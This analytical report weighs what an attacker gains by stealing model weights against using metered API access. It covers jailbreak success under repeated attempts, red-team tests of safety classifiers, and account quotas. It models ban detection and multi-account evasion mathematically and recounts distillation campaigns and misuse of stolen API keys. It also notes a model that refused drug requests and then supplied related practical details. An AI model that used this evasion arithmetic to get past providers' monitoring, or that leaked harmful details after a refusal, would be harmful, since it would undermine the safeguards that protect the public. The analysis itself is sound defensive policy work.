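A provider that wants to know how many attempts its refusals can withstand will usually test a small number and extrapolate. With the constants that Biroli fitted to a Qwen model with 7 billion weights (m = 4.40 and s = 1.76), about 37% of requests are still unbroken after 100 attempts, and that share is falling with an exponent of about 0.5. A provider that assumed this exponent stayed fixed would expect about 4% to remain unbroken after 10,000 attempts, but only 0.4% would under Biroli's curve.

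The paper's forecasts erred in the same way, but by different amounts. Biroli fitted each method to 100 attempts and compared its predictions with results for up to 10,000. Biroli's own curve was off by a factor of at most about 1.2 in predicting the unbroken share, the method of Feng and colleagues by up to 1.9, and a simple power law by 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and judge.

A small test set can cause the opposite mistake. A provider that tests a few hundred requests and sees the exponential drop may conclude that every refusal will soon fail. A wider set would probably include harder requests that the model keeps refusing for many more attempts. The provider might then give up on limiting attempts, even though a limit would still have kept the model from complying with the requests that matter most.

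Nobody knows which curve fits current frontier models. Biroli says that repeating the work on them would have taken too much computing power and broken the developers' terms of service. Developers could check by running the full-budget tests that Singh and Singh recommend, with enough requests that the hardest one doesn't determine the result.

### What the curves mean for someone with the weights

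Someone with stolen weights has little need for repeated jailbreaks, because further training can remove refusals. *Data Poisoning in LLMs* found larger models more susceptible to harmful training data than smaller ones. Biroli also tested a version of the 7-billion-weight Qwen model without safety training. The automated judge rated about half of the answers to a typical prompt as unsafe. The resistance in the other versions therefore came from training.

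The jailbreak curves therefore mainly apply to an attacker with metered access. They show how many attempts the attacker must pay for and how far a provider could reduce jailbreaks by limiting attempts. In the 2024 tests, a limit of 100 attempts per request would have kept the jailbreak success rate at 41% instead of 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at 11% instead of 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. An attacker could try to evade the limit by using more accounts, so its value depends on whether the provider can link attempts across accounts.

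Refusals also increase the number of submissions that repeated sampling takes, because a customer has to get past them and then get a working answer. Let r be the chance that a submission gets an answer and p the chance that an answer works. If the two are independent, each submission succeeds with probability r × p. If both are 1%, the probability is one in 10,000, and the customer needs about 30,000 submissions for a 95% chance of success. Reusing a prompt that gets an answer 20% of the time reduces this to about 1,500, plus about 100 to find the prompt. A thief who faces no refusals needs 299 submissions for the same chance of success.

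The customer in the earlier comparison could make 300 attempts. The thief can make 30,000, but in this example the extra attempts add almost nothing, and the thief's advantage comes almost entirely from removing the refusals. The extra attempts would matter only if the task itself were harder.

### Deployments with separate classifiers

The 2024 figures mostly measure refusals that developers had trained into the models. Hughes and colleagues switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, as someone misusing the model would. Later models with similar protection have not resisted repeated attempts much better. Feng and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, and with 1,000 attempts per request they succeeded on 89% or 93% of the requests, depending on the automated judge.

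Trained refusals sometimes fail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, without its production safeguards, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests on a single attempt, under grading that Anthropic describes as deliberately conservative. In many of the failures, the model refused a request about illegal drugs but then gave related practical details.

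For the most dangerous subjects, some developers now add separate classifiers that check the conversation. These make random variation less useful. A new wording may get past the model's own refusal, but a useful answer still has to contain the dangerous information, and the classifier can check the answer as well as the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A detector that takes little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second, more accurate classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal.

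Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk break, meaning a jailbreak that answered more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. No jailbreak answered all eight. An earlier version of the classifiers had 13 high-risk breaks in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaks on average. If attempts were independent, there would be one or none about 12% of the time. The new system may be stronger, but the difference could be due to chance.

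These results cannot be placed on the 2024 curve because Hughes and colleagues counted a single partial answer to a single request as a success, while Cunningham and colleagues required one method to work on most of a set of requests. Cunningham's testers also learned from earlier attempts, so one break in 198,000 attempts is not a fixed chance per attempt. Once somebody finds a jailbreak that works across many questions, others can use it without repeating the search until the provider blocks it. Experts outside the test programme found such jailbreaks for the system's immediate predecessor, using automated tools and substantial effort.

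Getting past a classifier can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. A customer who gets through may therefore get much less of the model's ability than a thief, who can ask directly. When a cybersecurity request triggered Claude Fable 5's classifiers, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead, according to Anthropic.

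Outside testers had little success bypassing the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1. One firm, Trajectory Labs, sent more than 6,500 requests in about 74 hours and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, it obtained an exploit with the help of a second, less capable model. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 200 queries, half harmful and half with both legitimate and harmful uses. The attacker extracted useful information for none of the harmful queries and two of the others. Anthropic says it does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

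The 2024 success rates are therefore a poor guide to how Anthropic's recent products handle requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They may still be reasonable estimates for models without such classifiers and for subjects the classifiers do not cover. Most of this evidence is from Anthropic's reports on its own products, and other developers' systems may perform differently.

Better classifiers also widen the gap between what a customer and a thief can get from the model, because the classifiers that withstood thousands of outside requests run only on Anthropic's servers. A larger quota wouldn't help a customer who can't get an answer in 6,500 requests, but a thief who has removed the model's refusals could get one on the first attempt.

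## What do quotas, prices and monitoring limit?

Besides running classifiers, providers cap each account's use, check the identity of some customers, review past requests and ban accounts. How much a thief gains by escaping these controls depends on how much they restrict customers.

### Caps on requests and spending

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google limit how many requests and tokens an account can use each minute and how much it can spend each month. OpenAI says it sets these limits to stop people from flooding the service, share access fairly and manage the load on its computers. None of these goals requires a quota low enough to prevent thousands of attempts at one task.

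The limits rise as a customer pays more. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists limits for that model of 1 million tokens a minute on the lowest paid tier, 4 million on the next and 40 million on the highest. *OpenAI API Rate Limits* (Cable, 2026) reports that accounts move up automatically and that $500 of credit is enough to reach the highest tier. In September 2025, a customer needed to have spent $1,000 to get 40 million tokens a minute on GPT-5. OpenAI had just raised that model's limit on the lowest tier from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute, according to *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* (Willison, 2025).

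Google caps a new paying customer's spending on its Gemini models at $250 a month. The cap rises to $2,000 once the customer has paid $100 and three days have passed since the first payment, and to at least $20,000 after $1,000 and 30 days.

The tiers in Anthropic's *Rate limits* have monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000. New customers may start with a lower cap, as a precaution against fraud, and the largest customers can negotiate terms with no monthly cap. The table shows how many attempts each of the three caps would buy. A short attempt is 20,000 output tokens, as in the earlier examples, and costs about $1 at $50 per million tokens, the price CloudZero gives for both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. For a long attempt, the table uses $429, the median cost of GPT-6 Astra's attacks on AISI's Zero Energy network.

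| Anthropic tier | Monthly cap | Short attempts | Long attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 500 | 1 |
| Build | $1,000 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Scale | $200,000 | 200,000 | 466 |

The earlier comparison gave a customer 300 attempts and a thief 30,000. A customer on the Start tier would get close to 300, but one on the Scale tier could make more attempts in a month than the hypothetical thief. Anthropic accepts up to 100,000 requests in a single batch. For an established customer, cost is therefore the main limit on the number of attempts. The 30,000 attempts would cost about $30,000 at the standard price, or half that at OpenAI's discounted rate for work that can wait.

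### A quota against a long cyberattack

AISI's largest cyber tests allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. An account could use that many in 100 minutes at GPT-6 Astra's lowest paid quota, or in two and a half minutes at the highest. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. An attempt that used 100 million tokens over that time would average about 108,000 a minute, so a new customer on the lowest quota could run nine such attempts at once without reaching the limit.

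Anthropic's rate limits count input and output tokens separately and exclude input that the model has already read and stored. This helps agents, which reread much of the same text at every step. The lowest standard limit for Claude Fable models is 100,000 output tokens a minute. At that rate, a run of 100 million tokens would finish within 17 hours even if all of them were output, which no real attack would require. A quota on tokens per minute would therefore not block a run of this size or slow it much.

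Spending caps could block an attack by someone with a new account and little time. On Anthropic's Start tier, a customer who had paid for one $429 attempt could not finish a second until the next month or until Anthropic raised the cap. Google's first tier would cut off a $429 attempt at $250. But customers of either company could reach a higher tier by building up a payment record, and an attack with GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of only $168.

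These figures describe quotas alone. A customer would also have to get past the cyber safeguards that AISI switched off for its tests.

### Approval for sensitive work

Access to some abilities depends on who the customer is. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved users fewer refusals for defensive security work. According to OpenAI, users get fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra only if they are approved for Daybreak Red, the stricter of two levels, and individuals cannot apply for it. A specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval, and OpenAI accepts requests for it only from network addresses on an approved list. Customers may not resell or share their access, and paying more does not guarantee approval.

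Individuals can apply for the lower level, Daybreak Blue. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they must pass a government ID check and, since September 1, 2026, log in with a physical security key. The ID check makes it harder for one person to hold many approved accounts, and the key makes those accounts harder to hijack.

Anthropic reserves its least restricted models for trusted partners and does not sell access in China. It has also added safeguards to its latest models that restrict biology research with possible weapons uses, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. These restrictions also affect legitimate scientists.

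### Monitoring requests and accounts

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the protections around Astra, the first model the company rated as having critical cyber capability. The model refuses harmful requests, classifiers check the exchange as it happens, and staff look for abuse afterwards. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves about one in twelve for the other layers to catch.

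For accounts it considers high-risk, OpenAI also has the model refuse a wider range of cyber requests and monitors more than the current conversation. The company warns that these checks will sometimes stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks unrelated to security.

Review after the fact is slower but can connect requests that look innocent on their own. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes investigations that start with leads from detection tools, staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who they were, and ban the accounts involved.

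This kind of review needs records. OpenAI lets some approved API customers use its models under Zero Data Retention, which limits the records available for review. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI requires these customers to set up a separate form of safety processing.

### Delay and detection

A quota and a ban restrict an attacker in different ways. Suppose each attempt at a harmful task has a 0.1% chance of success, so that 2,995 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Those attempts would take 30 days under a quota of 100 a day, and 300 days under a quota of 10 a day. By then, the victim might have fixed the flaw or the attacker might have given up. But an attacker who can wait has the same chance of success in the end.

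Now suppose that each attempt also has a probability d = 1% of getting the account banned, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The attacker gets another attempt only after a failure without a ban, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − d). Adding up the chances of succeeding on the first attempt, the second and so on gives:

P(success before a ban) = p + p(1 − p)(1 − d) + p(1 − p)²(1 − d)² + … = p / (p + d − pd)

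With these numbers, the attacker has a 9% chance of success. The formula has one more term than the earlier one for a defended network because here an attempt can both succeed and cause a ban.

The formula does not include the size of the quota, so raising the quota to 10,000 attempts a day would leave the chance of success at 9%. On average, the attacker succeeds or the provider bans the account after 91 attempts, which is less than one day's allowance, and a higher quota would only make that happen sooner. A thief running the same model has no account to lose and could make all 2,995 attempts, for a 95% chance of success.

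The table gives the chance of success before a ban for other values of p and d.

| Chance of success per attempt | 0.1% risk of a ban | 1% risk of a ban | 10% risk of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 53% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

The outcome depends almost entirely on the ratio of p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, to d, the chance that it is detected. Monitoring does little to prevent tasks that the model usually completes within a few tries, but it does a great deal to prevent those that need thousands, which are also the tasks where private sampling would be most useful. A better model raises p, so a provider has to raise d by the same factor to keep the odds the same.

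An attacker with several accounts can start again after a ban. If the provider cannot link the accounts, each one gives a separate 9% chance, and ten give:

1 − (1 − 0.091)^10 ≈ 61%

An attacker needs 32 accounts for a 95% chance of success. If the attacker has ten accounts and the first ban exposes them all, the chance falls back to 9%. Linking accounts imperfectly also helps the provider a lot. If each ban has an even chance of exposing all the attacker's remaining accounts, ten accounts give a 17% chance of success. An unlimited supply gives hardly more, because the provider will probably find them all after a ban or two. Identity checks and shared payment details can therefore matter more than the quota on any one account.

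### Where the model is too simple

The model gives every attempt the same 1% risk, but in practice flags cluster, because some ways of working on a task look suspicious throughout and others never do. If half of all attackers face a 2% risk per attempt and the other half face none, the average is still 1%, but the chance of success is 5% for the first half and eventually 100% for the second, or 52% overall. A provider that knew only its average detection rate would expect 9%. Averaging p over easy and hard tasks causes the same kind of error.

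A provider that bans accounts after one flag would also ban innocent people. Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged 0.05% of requests in real traffic. At that rate, someone who sends 100 requests a day has a 78% chance of at least one flag within 30 days. If the provider waits for three flags, the chance of a ban is 19%, and if it waits for ten, almost no such customer loses an account.

Waiting for several flags before banning an account gives an attacker more attempts. In the model, the attacker's chance of success is 9% if the provider bans the account at the first flag, 25% at the third and 61% at the tenth. The last figure is the same as for an attacker with ten accounts that are each banned at the first flag. Providers can soften this trade-off by having a person read the flagged exchanges, or by giving more weight to a request for a working weapon than to an ambiguous question about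 chemistry. However, reading takes time, which an attacker may be able to use.

The quota does make a difference if detection depends on time. Suppose investigators have a 10% chance of closing the account each day, regardless of how many attempts the attacker makes. The attacker's chance of succeeding before closure is then 9% with a quota of 10 attempts a day, 51% with 100 and 95% with 1,000. A low quota gives slow reviewers more time to act before an attempt succeeds. Real monitoring combines classifiers that act on each request with investigations that take days or weeks.

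The risk of a ban also depends on what counts as an attempt. A single answer of 20,000 tokens gives a classifier one exchange to judge, while an agent's attack on a network may involve thousands. If each request had a 0.1% chance of causing a ban, an attempt with 2,000 requests would have an 86% chance. Longer attempts raise p, but they also expose more of the attacker's work.

The hardest case for a provider is a task whose requests all look harmless, so that d is close to zero. Only the quota and the bill then limit the attacker, unless the number of requests is itself suspicious. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt looks ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts reveal an attempt to copy one of the model's skills.

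### Distillation at scale

That pattern comes from the best-documented case of mass evasion of a provider's limits. In February 2026, Anthropic said three Chinese companies had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. One reseller network controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

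The average is fewer than 700 exchanges per account. At the lowest standard limits that Anthropic listed for Fable models in late November, an account could send that many requests in about ten seconds. Per-minute quotas of that size would not have limited the three companies. Their need for so many accounts probably had more to do with account bans and Anthropic's prohibition on use from China.

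Anthropic detected the campaigns and linked accounts through network addresses, payment methods, timing and request metadata. Other companies in the industry confirmed some of the links. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. Detection still came after millions of exchanges. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within a day.

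ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises Anthropic's September findings, including a single operation attributed to Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges. That is more than nine times the February total for three companies.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence suggesting that new methods cut the data distillers collect by about 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Distillers value this material most. In Anthropic's tests, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a software benchmark, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries.

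Those scores come from *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report that also describes Anthropic's response. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack. A classifier with a false-positive rate below 0.1% blocks attempts to extract reasoning. Accounts that keep trying get tighter quotas, and since September 24 they have also had to pay for requests the classifier blocks. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

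The October figures measure how much useful data distillers get, and are weak evidence of how many requests they can still send. They do show that a provider can make a large volume of requests less useful to distillers without lowering everyone's quota. But a ban that takes effect after two hours can come too late. On the Start tier's limits for Fable models, an attacker could spend the whole $500 cap on 500 short attempts in 100 minutes. At p = 0.1%, that gives a 39% chance of at least one success before the ban. Fast detection and a low starting quota therefore work best together.

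### Stolen and resold access

An attacker can also use somebody else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the thief of an API key can sell it, run work at the owner's expense, and leave the owner to appear responsible. The thief also gets the owner's quota and good record, and is covered by the identity check that the owner passed.

In one case, criminals linked to the group ShinyHunters used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another, a single French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against political parties, media and think tanks. At 100 attempts a day, each with a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 88% after three weeks and 95% after a month. Real campaigns consist of many different tasks, so these figures only indicate how much time slow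 detection can give an attacker.

Most keys that leak in public soon stop working. Fishbein (2026), in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, found 647 AI keys in files that people had submitted to a malware-scanning service. About 99.5% no longer worked, and the three that still worked came from recent files. Fishbein infers that providers search the same service and cancel the keys they find. But many of the files were old, so some keys had had years to expire. The sample also excludes keys that criminals steal from a company's own systems and keep to themselves, like the one that worked for three weeks.

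Anthropic describes reseller networks that sell customers access through stolen keys, using up one key after another. Buyers cannot be sure which model they are getting. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude, but sent the requests to a different model and stole the buyers' credentials.

Stolen customer access does not automatically include the most restricted models. One Russian-speaking criminal stole an AI vendor's keys and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model before its release. Anthropic reports that every attempt to reach the model failed. But an approved partner's key gives access to any restricted model the partner may use, as the contractors' key to Mythos Preview shows.

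### Volume and hazardous requests

The distillation campaigns prove that determined organisations can get a very large number of answers from a model they don't own, but not that anyone could get 16 million answers to dangerous questions. Distillers mostly asked for ordinary coding, reasoning and analysis, which providers sell to everyone, so each request was unlikely to trigger a classifier. A person who needs explicit help with a weapon also has to get past classifiers, and testers rarely managed that with Anthropic's newer ones.

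Cyberattacks fall between these cases, because much of the work resembles legitimate security testing. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two university students, that kept Claude searching for flaws in security products around the clock. One of the group's automated searches produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month, and the group tested its exploits on private copies of the products. It targeted roughly fifty organisations before Anthropic banned the accounts. Ordinary customer access supplied enough inference for this repeated search with a private verifier.

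The biology cases were a concern more because of the danger of the research than the number of requests. McPhillips reports for CNN, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, that Anthropic described five cases in which users got round regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. A lower quota would have done little in these cases, since a few good answers can be enough for a trained scientist. The provider has to judge the purpose of the work, which may take information that no single request contains.

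Newer models appear in these records much less often. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, and the only misuse case in its report that involved either was distillation. Their stronger safeguards may explain this. But the models were also new for part of the period, and attackers may have preferred cheaper models that refused fewer requests, or Anthropic may have failed to detect them.

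When a task consists of harmless-looking requests, a thief's extra volume adds little to what a well-funded customer can already buy, though the thief avoids the risk of a later investigation. Escaping refusals and classifiers matters more than volume for an openly dangerous request. Secrecy and volume reinforce each other in tasks between these extremes, such as developing an exploit that takes thousands of slightly suspicious tries. The model will help with each try, but each one adds to a customer's risk of a ban.

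Nobody outside the providers can say how many harmful tasks are of that kind, because the published cases cover only detected misuse. They show how long some attackers lasted, but not how many others succeeded before they could be stopped. To estimate d, a provider could give outside testers ordinary accounts and realistic harmful projects, without telling its monitoring staff, and count how many projects the testers finish before they are banned.

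## How many attempts can an attacker's own hardware supply?

No provider counts the requests an attacker makes to a stolen model, but the attacker's chips can process only a limited number of tokens a day. That number depends on the chips' memory and speed and on the attacker's budget. It can be ample for an attacker with one target, even if a large customer can buy more tokens from a provider.

### Memory and shared work

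Most AI models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once, and the GPUs' memory has to hold the weights. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes a company that ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model with 753 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up about 1.5 terabytes, too much for a server with eight recent GPUs, which must also hold the work in progress. Compressed to about 4 bits per weight, it took up 465 gigabytes and fitted on four GPUs. Compression can make a model less accurate, though the company did not measure by how much.

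Bigger models need more chips to run, and the 2.8-trillion-weight Kimi K3 is too large for a conventional single server, according to vLLM (2026), a project that makes software for running models. The leading American labs do not publish the sizes of their models, so Kimi K3 is used here as a rough stand-in for a stolen frontier model.

To write one token, the GPUs read the necessary weights from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic for a single attempt. The system can therefore work on many attempts together and write a token for each of them from the same reading. If it handles B attempts at once and each step takes t seconds, the output is:

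tokens per second = B / t

If a step generates one token for each attempt and takes 20 milliseconds, one attempt produces 50 tokens a second. Running 200 attempts together produces 10,000 tokens a second in total, provided the step still takes 20 milliseconds. In practice, steps slow down as more attempts run together, because each attempt adds arithmetic and has its own text to keep in memory.

Sharing GPUs among many requests suits repeated sampling much better than a single urgent attempt. *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300*, by SemiAnalysis, a firm that measures AI hardware, reports that with this open-weight model of 1.6 trillion weights, each GPU processed about 72,000 tokens a second when every user received 50 tokens a second, but only 4,400 when every user received 200. An attacker who wants results four times sooner would need about 16 times as much GPU time per token.

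### Attempts per day

A system that processes 10,000 tokens a second would process 864 million a day. That is enough for 86,400 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, or about eight of 100 million, the limit in AISI's largest cyber tests. The hypothetical thief's 30,000 attempts, at 20,000 tokens each, would take just under 17 hours.

A published rate is close to this assumption. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens in one day in 2025, on GPUs that would have cost $87,072 to rent at $2 an hour each. That works out to about 227 eight-GPU servers, each generating an average of about 8,600 tokens a second while also processing 31,000 input tokens a second. At that rate, one server would need 19 hours for the 30,000 attempts.

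A thief with a single server would probably do worse, since DeepSeek ran a large cluster and tuned it for its own model. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 tokens a second per GPU for a chat workload, and a peak of 2,965. An eight-GPU server would therefore process between 7,900 and 23,700 tokens a second, but eight-ninths of the tokens in that test were input, so it would generate only about 900 to 2,600. At that rate, the 30,000 attempts would take between two and a half and eight days. Repeated sampling would probably be faster, because it reuses one prompt and spends little time on new input.

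### Why long runs are mostly re-reading

After each step of an agent's work, the software sends the model the whole history of the task again, with the latest result added at the end. If every step adds a tokens to the history, then n steps read a total of:

a + 2a + 3a + … + na = a × n(n + 1) / 2

Doubling the number of steps in a run roughly quadruples the tokens read. vLLM reports that in AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark built from real coding sessions, the median input was 142,000 tokens and the median output was 444. At those sizes, a run of 100 million tokens would consist of about 700 steps and contain only about 310,000 tokens of new output.

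The model has already processed most of the history, and the system caches the intermediate results so it doesn't have to repeat that work. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) counted nearly a billion tokens from one engineer's use of Anthropic's Claude Code over ten weeks. Re-reading from the cache made up 94.8% of the tokens, new input about 4.9% and output 0.4%. Cached text still requires some computation, because the model has to refer back to it for every new token it writes.

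A GPU that processes 72,000 tokens a second in agent runs writes only about 200 new tokens a second. A thief who wants thousands of fresh proofs or programs is limited by the output rate, so rates measured on agent runs cannot be used for short attempts.

### Long runs on rented hardware

vLLM tested three open-weight models on AgentX. The table converts the results into runs of 100 million tokens, with the hardware fully busy. The owner's cost per run uses vLLM's estimate of what the hardware costs to own and operate. The rental cost uses a price of $10.85 an hour for one B300 GPU in late November 2026, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Two of the three systems used a closely related chip, so their rental costs are approximate.

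| Model | Weights | GPUs | Runs per day | Owner's cost per run | Rental cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 428 billion | 2 | 121 | $0.90 | $4.30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 12 | 860 | $0.80 | $3.60 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 16 | 163 | $5.40 | $26 |

The cost of a run depends on a model's design as well as its size. DeepSeek V4 Pro has nearly four times as many weights as MiniMax M3 but costs slightly less per run, and it processes seven times as many tokens per GPU as Kimi K3. A thief cannot choose the design of the model they steal, so the cost of running it could fall well outside this range. The hardware matters too. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* reports 4,579 tokens a second per GPU on the previous generation of chips, less than half the rate in vLLM's test.

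Rental prices have risen steeply. Peng and colleagues cite on-demand rates of $3.70 to $5.90 an hour for a B200 GPU in June and July 2026, while EconoTimes gives $9.52 for late November. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later one is implied by market data and actual deals may be cheaper. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a similar gap for the older H100 in October, when the median advertised price was $3.53 an hour and the transaction price was $2.74.

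With the 16-GPU system, a thief could make ten long runs of a model the size of Kimi K3 within a working day. Making 30,000 runs would take about six months and cost $770,000 in GPU rental. The highest standard quota for GPT-6 Astra, 40 million tokens a minute, is three and a half times what these 16 GPUs can process, assuming both figures count re-read text the same way. On long tasks, a well-funded customer could therefore make more attempts than a thief with one of these systems.

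Electricity adds little to the cost. The hardware behind AgentX has more than 1,000 chips and draws roughly 2 megawatts, or about 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, one of the Kimi K3 runs would use about 5 kilowatt-hours. Vartziotis and colleagues' model implies about 25 kilowatt-hours for 100 million tokens, and an older estimator gives about 1 kilowatt-hour. Nobody has checked either estimate against a meter for texts this long. Even the highest figure would cost less than $4 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. But 16 such chips draw about 32 kilowatts continuously, as much as about 25 average American homes, so a person could not simply run them at home.

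### API prices for the same work

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised API prices. AISI says its own costs for the two open-weight models may have differed because it did not buy access from their developers.

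These prices are low because so much of a run is re-reading cached input, which is the cheapest kind of token. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) explains that output costs the most because the model has to generate it one token at a time, while new input costs less and cached input least. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) lists Opus 4.6 at $25 per million tokens of output, $5 for new input, $6.25 for input written to the cache and $0.50 for reading it back. At those rates, 100 million tokens in the mix that Vartziotis and colleagues counted would cost $87, almost exactly AISI's figure.

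Estimates that ignore the cache are much higher. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, put one 100-million-token attempt with Claude Mythos Preview at $12,500. Crosley, in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, points out that this is a ceiling because it charges every token at the output price of $125 per million. Mythos Preview's list prices were five times those of Opus 4.6. With the same discount for cached text, the run would have cost about $435.

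API prices are also a poor guide to hardware costs. GLM-5.2 has less than half as many weights as DeepSeek V4-Pro, yet its run cost 39 times as much. Sellers differ in how efficiently they run a model, how much they discount re-reading and how much profit they want.

### Whether theft saves money

DeepSeek's $1.19 is less than a third of what the same run would cost on GPUs rented at the late-November price. Anyone who wants the model only for occasional work would do better to buy access, even though its weights are free.

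Private hardware saves more when the alternative is paying for an expensive closed model. vLLM's makers calculate that the tokens their Kimi K3 system processes in an hour would cost $538 at Claude Opus 5's prices, compared with $37 on owned hardware. Renting the hardware at the late-November price would cost $174 an hour, reducing the advantage from nearly fifteenfold to threefold. vLLM's makers have an interest in reporting a large saving, and they note that the comparison ignores differences in quality. The comparison applies to theft only if a stolen model of Opus's quality would run about as fast as Kimi K3.

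The saving also depends on keeping the hardware busy. If a system costs H dollars an hour, processes R tokens a second at full load and works at a fraction u of that load, then:

cost per million tokens = H / (0.0036 × R × u)

Anyone who rents GPUs by the hour pays for idle time too, so at a tenth of full load, each token costs ten times as much. Peng and colleagues saw this effect when one developer used Claude for four weeks and then GLM models on the company's own hardware for another four. Reserving four GPUs for that developer around the clock would have cost $11.87 per million tokens, because the developer used only about 370 tokens a second on average. Claude, with its discount for cached text, cost $0.57 per million. These figures cover one person's usage and were reported by employees of a hardware manufacturer.

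At the rental price, someone with a stolen model of Kimi K3's size would have to make about 53 long runs a day before renting hardware became cheaper than paying Opus 5 prices for the same runs. Ten parallel runs would take up to seven hours and cost up to $1,200 in rent, compared with about $790 through the API. A thief with one target may therefore pay more than an API customer, even before counting the cost of the theft.

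Short attempts are different because they consist mostly of output tokens, which cost the most on an API. The 30,000 attempts would cost an API customer $15,000 to $30,000. At DeepSeek's 2025 rate and the October rental price for an H100, they would cost about $430. Even if a stolen frontier model ran ten times more slowly, they would cost about $4,300. A thief who samples on this scale every week would save a substantial sum, but doing it once would save far too little to justify breaking into an AI company.

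Someone with only a few tasks therefore has little financial reason to steal the weights. The theft instead gives them a model that no longer refuses their requests, and the provider cannot see what they ask.

### Ord's argument against the prices

The prices support Ord's argument that stolen weights lose value when inference is expensive, at least for a thief who runs the model on a commercial scale. One 16-GPU system costs about $1.5 million a year at the late-November rate and serves 48 agents at a time, so a service with a million users would need a huge number of these systems. Rising rents strengthen the argument because they make access to chips a scarcer advantage than access to weights. But Ord leaves out the provider's margin. A thief pays for the hardware but not for the developer's research or profit, so theft can cut the cost of inference as well as avoid the cost of training.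 In the Kimi K3 comparison, theft would cut the cost of inference by about two-thirds, as long as the hardware stayed busy.

GovAI's October 2025 version of the argument includes an exception missing from Ord's February 2025 essay. Misusers may need high performance on only a few tasks, such as getting information for chemical or biological weapons. If more inference improves performance, more models can reach the level they need, which may raise the risk. Writing exploits fits this exception better than getting weapons information does, because a program can check whether an exploit works.

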